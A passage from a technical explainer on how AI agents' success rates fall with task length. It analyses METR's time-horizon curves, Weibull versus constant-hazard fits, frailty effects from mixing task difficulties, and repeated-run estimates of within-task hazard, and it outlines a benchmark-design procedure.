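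### How far the results reach

These experiments show that the prefix assumption can fail, but they tested only two fairly small open-weight models on one synthetic task, and no agents. Failure rates also varied between sets of instances, with the same model and settings. On steps 19 to 24 of the short task, Qwen3-8B's rate was 0.018 in one experiment and 0.054 in another.

To apply the results to time horizons, we would also need to know how the number of steps requested relates to human time. Nobody has tested whether agent tasks that take people longer are also harder at the start. They plausibly are in software, where a bigger job often comes with more files and a longer description, much like the longer lists. But an agent can search files with a program, so it may handle extra material better than a model that has to find the 20th entry of a list by reading.

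### A procedure for benchmark builders

Benchmark builders could find out by using the same design with agents. The procedure below combines it with precautions from Peng and colleagues.

1. Write the long task first and cut the short one from its beginning. Keep the content, correct results and scoring of the shared part the same.
2. Put the checkpoint at a state that a program can test, such as a database that passes its tests after a change, and not at a fixed number of turns.
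3. Before running anything, fix the lengths, the checkpoint, the number of runs, the token and time limits, and the treatment of unusable answers.
4. Run every instance several times at both lengths, in mixed order, and record whether each run is correct at the checkpoint.
5. Apply the sign-flip test, and report the size of the gap along with its uncertainty.
6. If there is a gap, change one thing at a time. Give the agent the long task's materials with the short task's request, clear its history, or start it from a verified midpoint.

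The second step is harder with agents than with the chain of sums, because an agent that sees the whole job may sensibly do the parts in a different order. It would then seem to fail a checkpoint that it was going to reach later. A task whose parts have to be done in a fixed order avoids this problem. For example, an agent might have to change a database's structure before it can update the program that reads the database.

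Token and time limits can also distort the comparison. If both versions have the same total limit, the agent has less to spend on the shared part of the long one, so a gap in results may reflect that shortage. Peng and colleagues recommend testing with equal limits per stage as well as with equal totals. They also warn about faulty grading, citing an audit in which a reviewing agent disagreed with hand-written checks in 1.4% of cases and with tests reused from existing code changes in 32.4%. Grading errors at the second rate could easily hide a ten-point gap or create a false one.

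Researchers who can't run every instance of a benchmark twice can run half of the instances in the short version and the other half in the long version. Zhao split the existing results this way 200 times, and a test detected the gap in every split of the replication and in 76% of splits of the third experiment. This method can miss a change if length makes some instances harder and others easier, because the two effects may cancel out.

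## How does the success of AI agents fall as tasks get longer?

On METR's software tasks, agents' success falls more gradually with the time a task takes a human than it would under a constant hazard, meaning the same risk of failure in each further minute. A constant hazard would produce an exponential curve. Compared with an exponential curve that reaches 50% success at the same task length, agents fail more often on short tasks and less often on very long ones. Toby Ord proposed the exponential curve in May 2025 and gave it up in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton reanalysed the data. Two 2026 studies of other tasks report that success falls geometrically, with each extra step multiplying it by the same factor, or even faster, but their data only partly support this.

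### From human timings to a time horizon

METR starts by timing people on the tasks. For the first horizons, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, by professionals with about five years' experience on average. Researchers estimated how long another 21 tasks would take because they had no timings. The suite has since grown to 228 tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of them now rely on an expert's estimate, for example because too few people succeeded.

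An agent then attempts each task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. For tasks that produce a score, METR counts an attempt as a success only if the score reaches a human-level threshold. For the eight-hour machine-learning tasks, that threshold is the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours.

Finally, METR fits a curve to each agent's results:

success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

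where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. Statisticians call this curve log-logistic, because it becomes the familiar logistic S-shape when the horizontal axis shows the logarithm of time. If β is 1, each doubling of human time halves the odds of success. An agent with a one-hour horizon then has odds of 4 to 1 (80%) on 15-minute tasks and 1 to 4 (20%) on four-hour tasks.

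METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most probable, giving less weight to tasks that have many closely related tasks in the suite. It estimates the uncertainty by repeating the fit on thousands of random resamples of the task families, tasks and runs. The intervals are wide. For Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was nearly five hours, METR gives a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

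The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and equals h × (1/4)^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. Because h and β determine the whole curve, the 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement. An agent that improves on tasks it rarely completes can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon.

The curve gives the average success rate across tasks of a certain length, which can differ greatly from the agent's chance of completing any one of them. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, an agent's repeated runs of a task all succeeded or all failed. If each run had succeeded independently at the rate given by the curve, this would have happened in only about 60% of cases. An agent with a one-hour horizon therefore tends to solve some one-hour tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

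### How a few tasks can move the curve

METR's first estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 59 minutes, although the model completed almost 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical forum post, attributes this to the model's failure on every task that takes two to four hours. A smooth curve can't closely fit the results for both groups.

Failures on very short tasks also have a large effect on the fitted curve. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon and a β of 1, the curve gives a one-minute task a failure chance of about 1 in 720. A failure on that task counts more than nine times as heavily against the fit as a failure on a 12-hour task (before family weights), so the fitted curve becomes flatter, which raises the predicted chance of failure on short tasks. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) tested this by changing all of Claude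 Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

Errors in the human times also flatten the curve, because they mix up some short and long tasks. METR's analysis suggests that about 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. METR expects this noise to make 80% horizons too low and the most capable models' 50% horizons too high.

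METR thinks the choice of tasks matters more than any of these details. Excluding the publicly available tasks lowers the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model did so well on the public machine-learning tasks. Most models' horizons changed much less. When METR (2026) revised the suite and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, the new values generally lay within the old intervals.

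### A half-life for agents

Kwa and colleagues did not compare their curve with other formulas. In his half-life essay, Ord tried the simplest one in survival analysis, a constant hazard for each minute of human time:

success = 2^(−t/h).

Here h is both the 50% horizon and the half-life, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success.

Ord explains the constant hazard through subtasks. Suppose a long task is a chain of smaller ones and the agent has to pass them all. If the chance of passing each subtask depends only on how long it takes a person, the product of the success rates is the same whether an hour's work is divided into six ten-minute subtasks or into one of twenty minutes and forty of one minute.

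Under a constant hazard, the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives METR's March 2026 figures for the same model on the original suite as about 20 and 55 minutes, a ratio of 0.36. The ratio probably rose because METR had just removed a penalty on steep curves from its fitting procedure. The penalty was a mistake and had generally lowered 80% horizons. One model's ratio is therefore weak evidence for or against a constant hazard.

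Ord's evidence that an exponential curve fits the data was also informal. He drew exponential curves over METR's charts for six agents and judged that they fit about as well as the log-logistic curves, better for some agents and worse for others. He preferred the exponential because it has one parameter instead of two, and asked for a proper statistical comparison. He claimed only that the hazard was roughly constant on this suite of tasks.

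Human success rates fell more slowly than a constant hazard predicts. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply a rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks. He also gave a more mundane explanation, that the human data pool people of different ability. Even if each person had a constant hazard, the weaker ones would fail early, and the average curve would flatten as it came to reflect mainly the stronger ones. In a footnote, he warned that a mix of easy and hard tasks could also flatten an agent's curve.

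An agent can be good at recovering from mistakes and still have an exponential success curve, although Ord also took the shape as a sign that agents are not very good at it. In the two-state model described earlier, an agent that repairs 99 of every 100 slips still has an exponential curve, only with a much longer half-life. We therefore can't distinguish an agent that rarely errs from one that errs often and repairs nearly everything from the shape alone.

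### Hamilton's fits and Ord's change of mind

In January 2026 Hamilton fitted the Weibull curve, the usual next step up from a constant hazard, to METR's data:

success = exp(−(t/s)^κ).

The scale s stretches the curve along the time axis, and the shape κ sets how the hazard changes with task length. When κ is 1, the formula is Ord's half-life model. When κ is below 1, the fitted hazard falls as t grows. Each doubling of t lowers it by 24% if κ is 0.6 and by 35% if κ is 0.37.

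Zhao reports that Hamilton's values were between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. The table shows what such values mean for an agent or person with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| Curve | 1 minute | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 98.9% | 84% | 50% | 6% | 0.002% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.9 | 98.3% | 82% | 50% | 9% | 0.02% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 94.2% | 74% | 50% | 20% | 2.6% |
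| Weibull, κ = 0.37 | 85.9% | 66% | 50% | 31% | 14% |
| Log-logistic, β = 1 | 98.4% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 5.9% |

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted Hamilton's result because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a formula with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He reads the κ values as clustered around 0.6, with little change as models improved. On this reading, better models have a lower hazard at every length, but their curves keep about the same shape.

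Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a low κ, like that of people, because its 50% horizon was excellent but its 80% horizon was average. He was puzzled to find that its κ resembled that of other agents. He suspects noise, since there is little data for any single model.

The gap between people and agents is also uncertain. Ord takes it to mean that their success still falls off differently on long tasks, but by his earlier point about pooling, part of the gap between 0.37 and 0.6 could come from averaging over people of different ability.

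The data barely distinguish the Weibull curve from METR's log-logistic one. Hamilton found that the log-logistic fitted slightly better, while Ord slightly favours the Weibull as more plausible before looking at the data. The choice is difficult because, as the table shows, the log-logistic curve and the Weibull with a κ of 0.6 are close around the 50% horizon and differ mainly on very short and very long tasks. Forecasts of 99% reliability are therefore especially uncertain.

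METR's own comparison had a similar outcome. METR left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each formula to the rest and predicted the missing results. The Weibull and the ordinary logistic fit did about equally well, and a logistic fit that gave all models the same β did best. Nguyen and Fithian then let the shared-β curve bend, which improved its predictions of left-out results on all 12 of their measures.

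The bend also makes it harder to read these curves as showing how the hazard changes during a single task. Agents' success hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. If the curves showed the hazard within a task, agents would almost stop failing after the second minute and start again after the thirtieth. Differences between the tasks are a more natural explanation. Zhao proved that a fitted shape below 1 is compatible with a constant or even rising hazard within each task, so Hamilton's fits describe how success varies across METR's tasks but don't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works.

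### Does success fall faster than geometrically?

Measuring task length in steps rather than human time tests more directly whether errors compound at a constant rate, because the number of steps may not grow in proportion to human time. If the number of steps grew as t^0.6, a task four times as long would take only 2.3 times as many steps, and a constant error rate per step would produce exactly a Weibull curve with a κ of 0.6.

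In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) report that agents' success falls faster than geometrically as tasks get longer. They tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They ran each model three times per task with each of two agent programs, which gave 23,392 completed runs. The results below are for the simpler program, which has no added memory.

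The researchers grouped tasks by the estimated time a human would need, so they had to assume relative step counts to test for geometric decay. They assumed that medium tasks take twice as many steps as short ones and long tasks four times as many. Under geometric decay, a model that completes 80% of short tasks should complete 64% of medium tasks and 41% of long ones.

They give two examples of models that did worse than predicted. Mistral Nemo completed 53.5% of short tasks, so it should have completed 28.6% of medium tasks, but it completed only 12.1%. Qwen3 30B should have completed 33.0% of long tasks but completed 22.2%.

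The same calculation for all ten models gives a different result. The table keeps doubling the number of steps with each length category, so it treats very long tasks as having eight times as many steps as short ones.

| | Short (up to 5 minutes) | Medium (5 to 30 minutes) | Long (30 to 120 minutes) | Very long (over 2 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |
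| Average of the ten geometric predictions | – | 62.1% | 45.6% | 29.0% |
| Models above their own prediction | – | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Average success is slightly below the geometric prediction for medium tasks, above it for long ones and far above it for very long ones. The gap reverses even in the two examples, with Mistral Nemo exceeding its prediction on long tasks (12.1% against 8.2%) and Qwen3 30B on very long tasks (34.3% against 10.9%). Average success also rises slightly from long to very long tasks, which can't happen along a single survival curve.

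These results don't rule out compounding errors, because the assumed step counts are rough. In the paper's examples, short software tasks take 4 to 6 steps and long ones 15 to 25, which fits the assumption. But document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, so the "long" group includes many tasks that take an agent few steps.

Khanal and colleagues attribute the fast decay to positively correlated errors, meaning that an agent that has made one mistake is more likely to make another. But for a fixed error rate per step, this correlation usually makes a flawless run more likely because it concentrates the errors in fewer runs, as in the earlier example where all the errors fell in a tenth of the outputs. Correlation lowers the success rate only if it also increases the total number of errors, and extra errors that follow a fatal one have no effect because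 the run has already failed.

As further evidence, they report that the share of GLM-4.5 Air runs that ended before completing even the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. However, each task had only three to six subtasks whatever its length, so the first subtask of a two-hour task involves much more work than that of a short one. Even with a constant error rate, more runs would end before completing it.

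### Averages that no single error rate can produce

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Shubhra Mittal set the number of steps directly. She tested nine models, most of them from 2024, on four artificial tasks of 2 to 32 steps. The models had to keep account balances, follow a variable through a series of assignments, edit a string repeatedly, or follow a hidden chain by calling a tool that revealed the next link each time.

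Mittal compared several shapes of decline for each of the 36 combinations of model and task. The constant-error formula was the best in 28 of them. It puts the chance of completing H steps at r^H if each step succeeds with probability r. She reports an average r of 0.61 and uses it to project success rates at the lengths of well-known benchmarks and at 100 steps, her figure for the length of production tasks.

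No single value of r produces the paper's projections. An r of 0.61 gives a success rate of only 2% at eight steps, compared with the paper's projection of 42%. That 42% requires an r of 0.90, and the projected 24% at 100 steps requires 0.986.

Averaging over models and tasks could explain the difference. The average success rate at length H is the mean of the individual values of r^H, so combinations of model and task with an r near 1 keep the average up at lengths where all the others have failed. The last row of the table shows an invented mix with the same average r, 0.61, in which 24% of combinations never fail, 27% have an r of 0.95, and 49% have an r of 0.23.

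| | 8 steps | 15 steps | 20 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mittal's projection | 42% | 36% | 33% | 30% | 24% |
| 0.61 to the power H | 2% | 0.06% | 0.005% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| Average over the invented mix | 42% | 37% | 34% | 30% | 24% |

The mix comes within a percentage point of every projection. The paper doesn't describe such a calculation, but this reconstruction is probably close to what happened. If so, the 24% at 100 steps mostly reflects the share of combinations in which a strong model had an easy task and made hardly any mistakes within 32 steps, rather than the chance that a typical agent finishes a 100-step task. Those tests were too short to show what happens at 100 steps.

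The geometric fits for individual combinations are better evidence than the projections. They suggest that a constant error rate is a fair description when a model repeats one kind of step. It works less well on the tool task, where the strongest models' success rates dropped suddenly as the task got longer. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time at two and four steps and 87% of the time at eight. A constant error rate would then predict 76% success at 16 steps, but the model succeeded in 13% of runs. Each of these figures may come from only about 15 runs, since all the rates are multiples of one fifteenth, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance.

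Mittal also concludes that the hazard rises during a run, because accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. But these averages include steps after the first error, and the models rarely recovered, so later steps would look worse even if the chance of a first error had stayed constant.

Finally, Mittal varied the context while keeping the number of operations the same. When the model got a shortened history, success fell more steeply as tasks got longer. When it got all the operations in one message, success was lower overall but fell at about the same rate. She infers that the number of steps causes the decline, not the length of the context. But the shortened history also left out some of the model's earlier work, so the comparison shows that this work was useful and doesn't rule out that a long context does harm.

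### What recovery, feedback and task choice do to the curves

METR's curves include the effect of an agent's recovery from its own errors, as *The Ineliminable Anchor* notes. If an agent with a constant hazard learned to repair half of its otherwise fatal errors at every task length, its half-life would double and its curve would keep the same shape. The curve would flatten only if the agent repaired a larger share of these errors on long tasks.

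Better recovery from errors seems to have lengthened the tasks that agents can complete. Kwa and colleagues reviewed failed runs and found that GPT-4 kept repeating a failed action in 12 of its 31 runs, while the later model o1 did so in 2 of 32. Half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task too early.

Tests that measure task length in steps can give models much less chance to correct mistakes. In Mittal's string-editing task, one wrong edit makes every later string wrong, and the model gets no feedback that it made a mistake, so nearly every mistake lowers the success rate. Khanal and colleagues gave their agents tools and feedback, but they limited the steps and tokens and stopped any run in which the agent made the same call three times within six steps. These rules probably ended some runs that would have recovered, and they are more likely to affect long tasks, which would make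 success fall more steeply with length.

Feedback from tools helps an agent notice mistakes it needs to fix. Kwa and colleagues found that agents struggled without clear feedback. Agents also did worse on "messier" tasks, which more closely resemble real work, even after controlling for how long the tasks take humans. If the longer tasks in a test suite were also messier, the success rate would fall faster with task length for that reason alone.

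Feedback alone does not stop scores from falling as tasks get longer, though. The agent could run tests in Khanal and colleagues' software tasks, but its average score with partial credit still fell from 0.90 on short tasks to 0.44 on very long ones. In document processing, the score fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. The number of tool calls probably matters more than feedback here, since the document tasks needed far fewer calls than software tasks that would take a human the same time.

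On some sets of tasks, the decline in success with length can even disappear. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although the price should roughly reflect the hours of work. The METR researcher who reports this result does not know why.

The measured horizon also depends on whose work is timed. When METR timed work on its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it, and agents' success matched what one would predict from the contractors' times. Multiplying every human time in a suite by ten would multiply the horizon by ten but leave β and κ unchanged.

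## Does an agent's risk of failure really decline as it works?

METR's data do not show that an agent's risk of failure declines as it works. A mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the falling hazard in Hamilton's Weibull fits, even if the hazard is constant or rising within every task. Repeated runs of the same task help separate the effect of this mix from changes in the hazard within a task, and Zhao used them to estimate that the hazard rises for several leading models. But the evidence for a rise depends on the prefix assumption, and it disappears in METR's newer data when the analysis includes only tasks with human timings.

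### How a mix of tasks produces a falling hazard

Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 hours on easy tasks and 30 minutes on hard ones, and that the two kinds are equally common at every task length. The hazard is constant within each kind, so in any hour of work the agent fails about 7% of the easy tasks it has not yet failed and 75% of such hard tasks.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average |
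|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 97% | 50% | 73% |
| 1 hour | 93% | 25% | 59% |
| 2 hours | 87% | 6% | 47% |
| 4 hours | 76% | 0.4% | 38% |

If the averages are treated as one survival curve, the agent seems to become more reliable, but only because the mix of tasks among the successes changes. On that reading, 41% of runs fail in the first hour, 21% of the remaining ones in the second, 11% in the third and 8% in the fourth. Hard tasks make up half of all tasks, but only 21% of the successes at one hour and 7% at two hours. At four hours almost every success is on an easy task, so the pooled hazard is close to that of the easy tasks.

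A Weibull curve through the averages at one and four hours has a shape (κ) of 0.44, even lower than the value of about 0.6 that Ord reads from Hamilton's fits. The curve gives 49% at two hours, close to the true 47%, so no one could tell from a noisy benchmark that the formula is wrong.

Statisticians call the unobserved difficulty of a task its frailty, and treat it as a number that multiplies the hazard in every run of that task. The term comes from research on death rates. *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation* describes an imaginary trial in which an undiscovered gene gives half of the untreated patients a constant hazard of 0.5 and the other half 0.1. The pooled hazard starts at 0.3 and falls to about 0.15 after five units of time, because most of the high-risk patients have died. *Measuring and modeling interventions in aging* (2018) adds that frailty can make a population's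 death rate level off at advanced ages even while each person's risk keeps increasing.

METR's data are harder to interpret than a trial's, because researchers follow patients over time but see each METR task at only one length.

### Which hazards fit the same curve

Zhao worked out which hazards within tasks could produce a given success curve. In the model, an agent completes a task of length t with probability

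p = exp(−Z × (t/s)ᵏ),

where Z is the task's frailty, s is a scale shared by all tasks and k is the within-task shape. If k is above 1, the hazard rises as the task goes on, and if it is below 1, the hazard falls. Frailty varies between tasks, but its distribution is the same at every length.

Under these assumptions, mixing tasks of different difficulty can make the average curve flatter than the curve of a single task, but never steeper. Zhao proved that an average Weibull curve with fitted shape κ can come from tasks whose own shape k is any value equal to or greater than κ, but not from tasks with a lower k. A κ of 0.6 could therefore come from equally difficult tasks with a falling hazard (k = 0.6), from tasks of varying difficulty with a constant hazard (k = 1), or from tasks that vary even more and have a rising hazard (k = 2). A larger benchmark would give a more precise estimate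 of κ but could not distinguish these cases. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and varying difficulty, a Weibull fit gave a κ of 0.53.

For METR's log-logistic curve, the slope β sets the lower limit on k in the same way. A β above 1 implies a rising hazard, and β is above 1 when an agent's 80% horizon is more than a quarter of its 50% horizon. Zhao estimated β above 1 for 15 of 32 models in the older of METR's two public data releases, but for only one of 20 in the newer one. The estimate for GPT-5 fell from 1.11 to 0.79. The result also depends on the choice of formula, since Hamilton's Weibull fits put κ below 1 for every model and so never rule out a falling hazard. Because the two formulas fit about equally well, the success curve alone is weak evidence of the hazard's direction.

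### What repeated runs add

Running each task twice shows how much difficulty varies between tasks. In the example with two kinds of task, an agent completes an easy one-hour task in both runs 87% of the time and a hard one 6% of the time, for an average of 47%. If all one-hour tasks were equally difficult, each with a 59% chance of success, both runs would succeed only 35% of the time. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian likewise found that an agent's runs of the same task usually all succeed or all fail, which is more agreement than equal difficulty would produce.

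The 47% is also the agent's average success rate on two-hour tasks, because with a constant hazard, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task of the same kind. The general rule follows from squaring the formula for p:

p² = exp(−2Z × (t/s)ᵏ) = exp(−Z × (2^(1/k) × t/s)ᵏ).

The chance that two runs both succeed at length t therefore equals the chance that one run succeeds at 2^(1/k) times that length. When task length is plotted on a logarithmic axis, the two-run curve is the one-run curve shifted left by 1/k doublings. The shift is one doubling if the hazard is constant, less than one if it rises, and more than one if it falls.

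The next table applies the rule to an agent with a one-hour horizon and a β of 0.8. The three hazards give the same success rates for single runs but different rates for two runs.

| | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run succeeds | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Both succeed, falling hazard (k = 0.8) | 60% | 33% | 14% |
| Both succeed, constant hazard (k = 1) | 64% | 36% | 16% |
| Both succeed, rising hazard (k = 2) | 70% | 43% | 20% |

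Two runs agree most often when k is high. A high k means a steep curve for each task, and steep curves can average out to a gentle one only if the tasks differ greatly in difficulty.

We can test whether the hazard rises or falls without assuming a Weibull shape. If the average hazard does not rise as a task goes on, doubling the task's length at most doubles the total hazard. An agent should then complete a two-hour task at least as often as it completes two one-hour tasks in a row. If it completes the two-hour task less often than that, the average hazard must rise at some point between one and two hours.

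All this assumes that runs of a task are independent once its difficulty is fixed, and that the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. The choice of tasks can break the second condition. Some benchmark makers might drop tasks that every model or no model solves, because they don't help to rank models. But runs of those tasks are the most likely to have the same outcome. In one of Zhao's examples, the hazard is constant, but dropping those tasks lowers the estimated k from 1 to about 0.6, so the hazard seems to fall.

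### What METR's runs show

METR has published the results of individual runs, so Zhao could apply this method to real agents. The older release contains 170 tasks and about 41,600 runs, and the newer one contains 228 tasks and about 24,000 runs. The two releases share 155 tasks, so they are not independent tests.

For each model, Zhao fitted a log-logistic curve to the success rates of single runs, then found how far to shift it to best match the two-run rates. The two-run rate for a task is the share of pairs of runs in which both succeeded. With six successes in eight runs, that is 30 of 56 ordered pairs, or 54%. Resampling whole families of related tasks gave a 95% interval for each estimate.

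Runs launched at the same time may fail together for reasons unrelated to the task, such as a server problem. This would make them agree more often and raise the estimate of k. Zhao therefore grouped runs into batches at least an hour apart and repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs from different batches.

Zhao counted a model as leading if its 50% horizon was at least 100 minutes. The table shows how many of these models had a 95% interval for k entirely above 1, which indicates a rising hazard under the method's assumptions. The totals vary because some models had too little data for some of the analyses.

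| Data used | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All tasks weighted equally | 5 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| Only tasks of up to four hours | 3 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
| Only tasks with human timings | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated times | – | 0 of 6 |

Using only pairs of runs from different batches gave estimates of k from 2.3 to 4.1 in the older data and from 1.5 to 2.2 in the newer data. GPT-5's estimate was 3.3 in the older data, so it was about as likely to succeed in both of two runs of a task as in one run of a task 1.23 times as long. With a constant hazard, the longer task would have been twice as long. For two of the five models in the older data, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, every available pair came from different batches, so the batch analysis adds no separate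 check.

Zhao also reports that Alfredo Merlet Echavarría used the same data to measure how much shorter the 50% horizon becomes when four runs must all succeed. A constant hazard would make it four times shorter. The horizon was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter on average, which corresponds to a k of about 1.6.

None of Zhao's main analyses found an interval for k entirely below 1. But many of the intervals include values on both sides of 1, so the results don't rule out a falling hazard.

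### Why human timings change the result

The result for tasks with human timings is the most serious weakness in the evidence from the newer data. Having fewer tasks widens the intervals, which could explain some of the change from nine models to none, but the estimates of k also moved towards 1. Across all eligible models, the median k was about 1.5 with every task, 1.3 with human-timed tasks and 1.0 with tasks with estimated times. The last figure comes from 13 models rather than 20, so it is not fully comparable.

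Combining the two kinds of task may therefore have raised k. METR acknowledges that most of its longer tasks have no human timings, so the share of tasks with estimated times grows with length. If the tasks with estimated times are harder for agents than timed tasks of the same stated length, success will fall more steeply in the combined data than in either group alone, and the method will give a higher k. Zhao considers this change in the mix a possible explanation but did not show that it was the cause.

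Errors in the human times could also bias k, usually in the opposite direction. If the recorded times scatter randomly around the true ones, the success curve flattens and k comes out too low. A rough correction for this raised the leading models' median k from 1.9 to 2.3 in the newer data and from 2.6 to 2.9 in the older. The correction would be too large if the true times instead scattered around the recorded ones, which can happen when experts give several different tasks the same round number. The size of the errors is also uncertain. METR suggests that correcting them could cut leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

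Zhao also has to assume that the single-run curve is log-logistic, but Nguyen and Fithian found that it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Leaving out tasks under eight minutes made little difference, and k stayed above 1 for four of five leading models in the older data and nine of ten in the newer data. But when Zhao allowed the curve to take any falling shape, the intervals became so wide that they all included a constant hazard.

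Independence between runs is also hard to check. Zhao found no clear sign that runs in the same batch agreed more than runs in different batches, but in simulations the test detected a correlation of 0.1 at most 13% of the time. Using runs from different batches also doesn't make them independent if someone chose which tasks to rerun based on earlier results.

### A similar result from a different method

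*The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact*, an anonymous submission to the 2027 ICLR machine-learning conference, independently reached a closely related conclusion. According to Zhao, it also used repeated runs from METR's data and found within-task shapes above 1 after correcting for differences in difficulty.

Zhao's estimate of k requires a log-logistic success curve across tasks. The submission instead assumes a Weibull hazard within each task and allows difficulty to have any distribution. Its estimates are the k and the distribution that make the observed runs most probable. Because the two methods make different assumptions, their agreement makes it less likely that a particular formula caused the result. But both used METR's runs and assumed that the distribution of difficulty does not change with task length, so the agreement is not a replication. According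 to the submission, its data cannot test that assumption.

The two claims in its title need different amounts of evidence. The first is that the fitted curves don't establish that agents' hazard falls within tasks. This holds even if every estimate from repeated runs is wrong, because pooling alone can produce a falling hazard. The second claim, that the hazard rises within tasks, depends on those estimates and on the assumption about difficulty.

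### A rising estimate without a rising hazard

If longer tasks are harder from the first step, the method can indicate that the hazard rises during a task when it does not. Suppose the hazard at every point of a task is proportional to the task's full length raised to the power d. The submission showed that results recorded only at the end of tasks then give an estimate of k + d instead of k.

Suppose k is 0.8 and d is 0.7. The hazard then falls as the agent works through any one task, but a four-hour task is about 2.6 times as hazardous as a one-hour task after the same elapsed time, such as ten minutes. The estimated shape is 1.5, so the hazard appears to rise. Running each task more times would not correct this, because all runs of a task have the same length.

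Difficulty of this kind breaks the prefix assumption, which also failed in Zhao's experiments with chains of sums. Zhao recorded where each run first went wrong, so he could apply the submission's method to the same model in two ways. In one comparison with Qwen3-8B, the estimate of k was 7.5 from only the final results of tasks of different lengths, but 4.2 from checkpoints within the 48-step task.

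The size of this difference is unreliable because the method tends to overestimate k in simulations. But the estimate from final results was higher in all five comparisons, while simulations that satisfied the prefix assumption produced the same clear separation in only one of 240 runs. The hazard rose within the chains of sums for at least some instances, so the final results showed the correct direction there but probably overstated the rise.

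The leading agents' estimates could be too high for the same reason, if longer software tasks are harder from the start. The strength of this effect in METR's tasks is unknown, so their final results can't show whether k would still be above 1 without it.

### The case for a falling hazard

Hamilton (2026) based the idea of a falling hazard on an analogy with cancer. A blue whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a person and lives longer, but it does not get cancer a thousand times as often, probably because large animals evolved better error correction. Hamilton suggested that agents might likewise become more robust as they work, and took a κ below 1 as a sign that success comes from overcoming problems along the way.

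On some tasks, an agent may face its greatest risk at the start, when it has to understand the instructions and choose an approach, and much less once it has a working plan. For tasks with human timings, the newer data don't rule out such a decline. Hamilton also recognised that task length and difficulty are so strongly correlated in METR's data that they are nearly the same thing, and therefore used the combined term "task time/difficulty". Ord had already warned in his half-life essay about mixing easy and hard tasks.

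The cause of the decline doesn't matter for predicting an agent's success on a randomly chosen task from the same suite. If the Weibull curve fits, it gives the right average success rate whether the hazard falls as the agent works on a task or the tasks differ in difficulty. So Ord was right to use the new fits to revise his predictions for tasks much shorter or longer than the 50% horizon.

An observer who doesn't know how hard the task is can also lower their estimate of the risk as the run continues. In the example with two kinds of task, an agent that has made no mistake after an hour is probably working on an easy task. Its chance of failing in the next hour is 21%, compared with 41% at the start. The estimate falls because the observer has learned something about the task, not because the agent has become more reliable. The observer can only make this inference if they can tell that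 the run is correct so far.

The two explanations have different implications for using and training agents. Replacing an agent with a fresh one halfway through a task would bring back the high initial hazard if agents become more reliable as they work, but the replacement would face the same hazard as the original agent if the decline comes from the mix of tasks. Hamilton recommends training models so that their hazard falls over time, as people's seems to, but the curve gives no particular reason to do this if differences in task difficulty explain it.

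Checkpoints in agents' runs would give more direct evidence, as they did for the chains of sums. Researchers could compare how often one run finishes with how often two runs of the same task both reach the halfway point without an error. If both runs reach halfway more often than one run finishes, the hazard must be higher in the second half than in the first for at least some tasks, whether or not the prefix assumption holds.

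## How are gains in capability separated from the effect of length?

A newer model can complete longer tasks either because it fails less often at every length or because its success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer. METR's data point mainly to the first explanation. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, reports that horizons double about every 3.6 months, roughly twice the pace that Kwa and colleagues published in 2025. Correcting the human task times changes this growth rate little, but any single horizon could be off by a factor of two.

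### Two ways to improve

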